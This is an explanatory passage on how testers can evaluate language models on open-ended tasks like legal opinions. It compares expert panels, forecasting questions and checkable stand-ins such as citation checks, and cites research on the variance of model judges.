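These tests work only if someone can tell which answers are right, and there may be no answer key for a business strategy or a long legal opinion. A tester then has three main options, each with a different weakness.

| Method | Example | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Five lawyers grade each opinion | That the view they agree on is correct |
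| Questions that resolve later | The model forecasts the outcome of a court case | That good forecasts mean good advice |
| Checkable stand-in | An assistant checks the citations in each opinion | That accurate citations mean a sound conclusion |

Expert panels can judge the whole task, including whether an opinion addresses the client's problem. But the experts may share a mistaken view or overrate fluent answers. Both errors are less likely if they write down their own answers before seeing the model's and don't know which model wrote which response.

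Panels also need enough judges. The evidence comes from research on language models as judges, but the same arithmetic applies to people. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that differences in how generously judges scored accounted for more than 94% of the variance in results on MT-Bench under the default settings. If the same judge scores every model, its general strictness won't affect the ranking, but favouring one model's style may. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding questions can't remove the error from such preferences. If judges' preferences for particular models have a standard deviation of 4 points, one judge leaves an error of 4 points however many questions there are. Averaging four independent judges reduces it to 2 points, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 1.

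Testers can grade a model's forecasts against what happens, without relying on anyone's opinion of the answer, and the model can't have memorised an outcome that hasn't happened yet. A single result is weak evidence, because well-calibrated forecasts of 80% are wrong one time in five. The tester needs many forecasts and has to wait for the outcomes, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Some advice can't be graded this way. If a company follows a model's strategy and its sales rise, nobody can observe what would have happened with a different strategy.

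The easiest option is usually to test the model on a stand-in for the new task whose results can be checked. A tester can verify the dates and calculations in a report, use old cases with known outcomes, or insert errors into a document and count how many the model finds. Failure is informative, since a legal opinion that cites invented cases is unreliable, but success is harder to interpret because the tester must still infer that it carries over to the full task. On HalluHard, for example, real references often failed to support the claims they were attached to, so a test that checked only whether references existed would have missed those errors.

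A tester can check whether citation accuracy predicts the quality of a model's opinions by having experts grade a sample of, say, 100 opinions while an assistant separately checks the citations in each. If the inference holds, opinions with accurate citations will also get better grades. The comparison has to be made within each model, because results pooled across models can mislead. Any mistakes the experts make will also affect the comparison, so using citation checks in place of expert grading can save the experts time but can't show that their grades were right.
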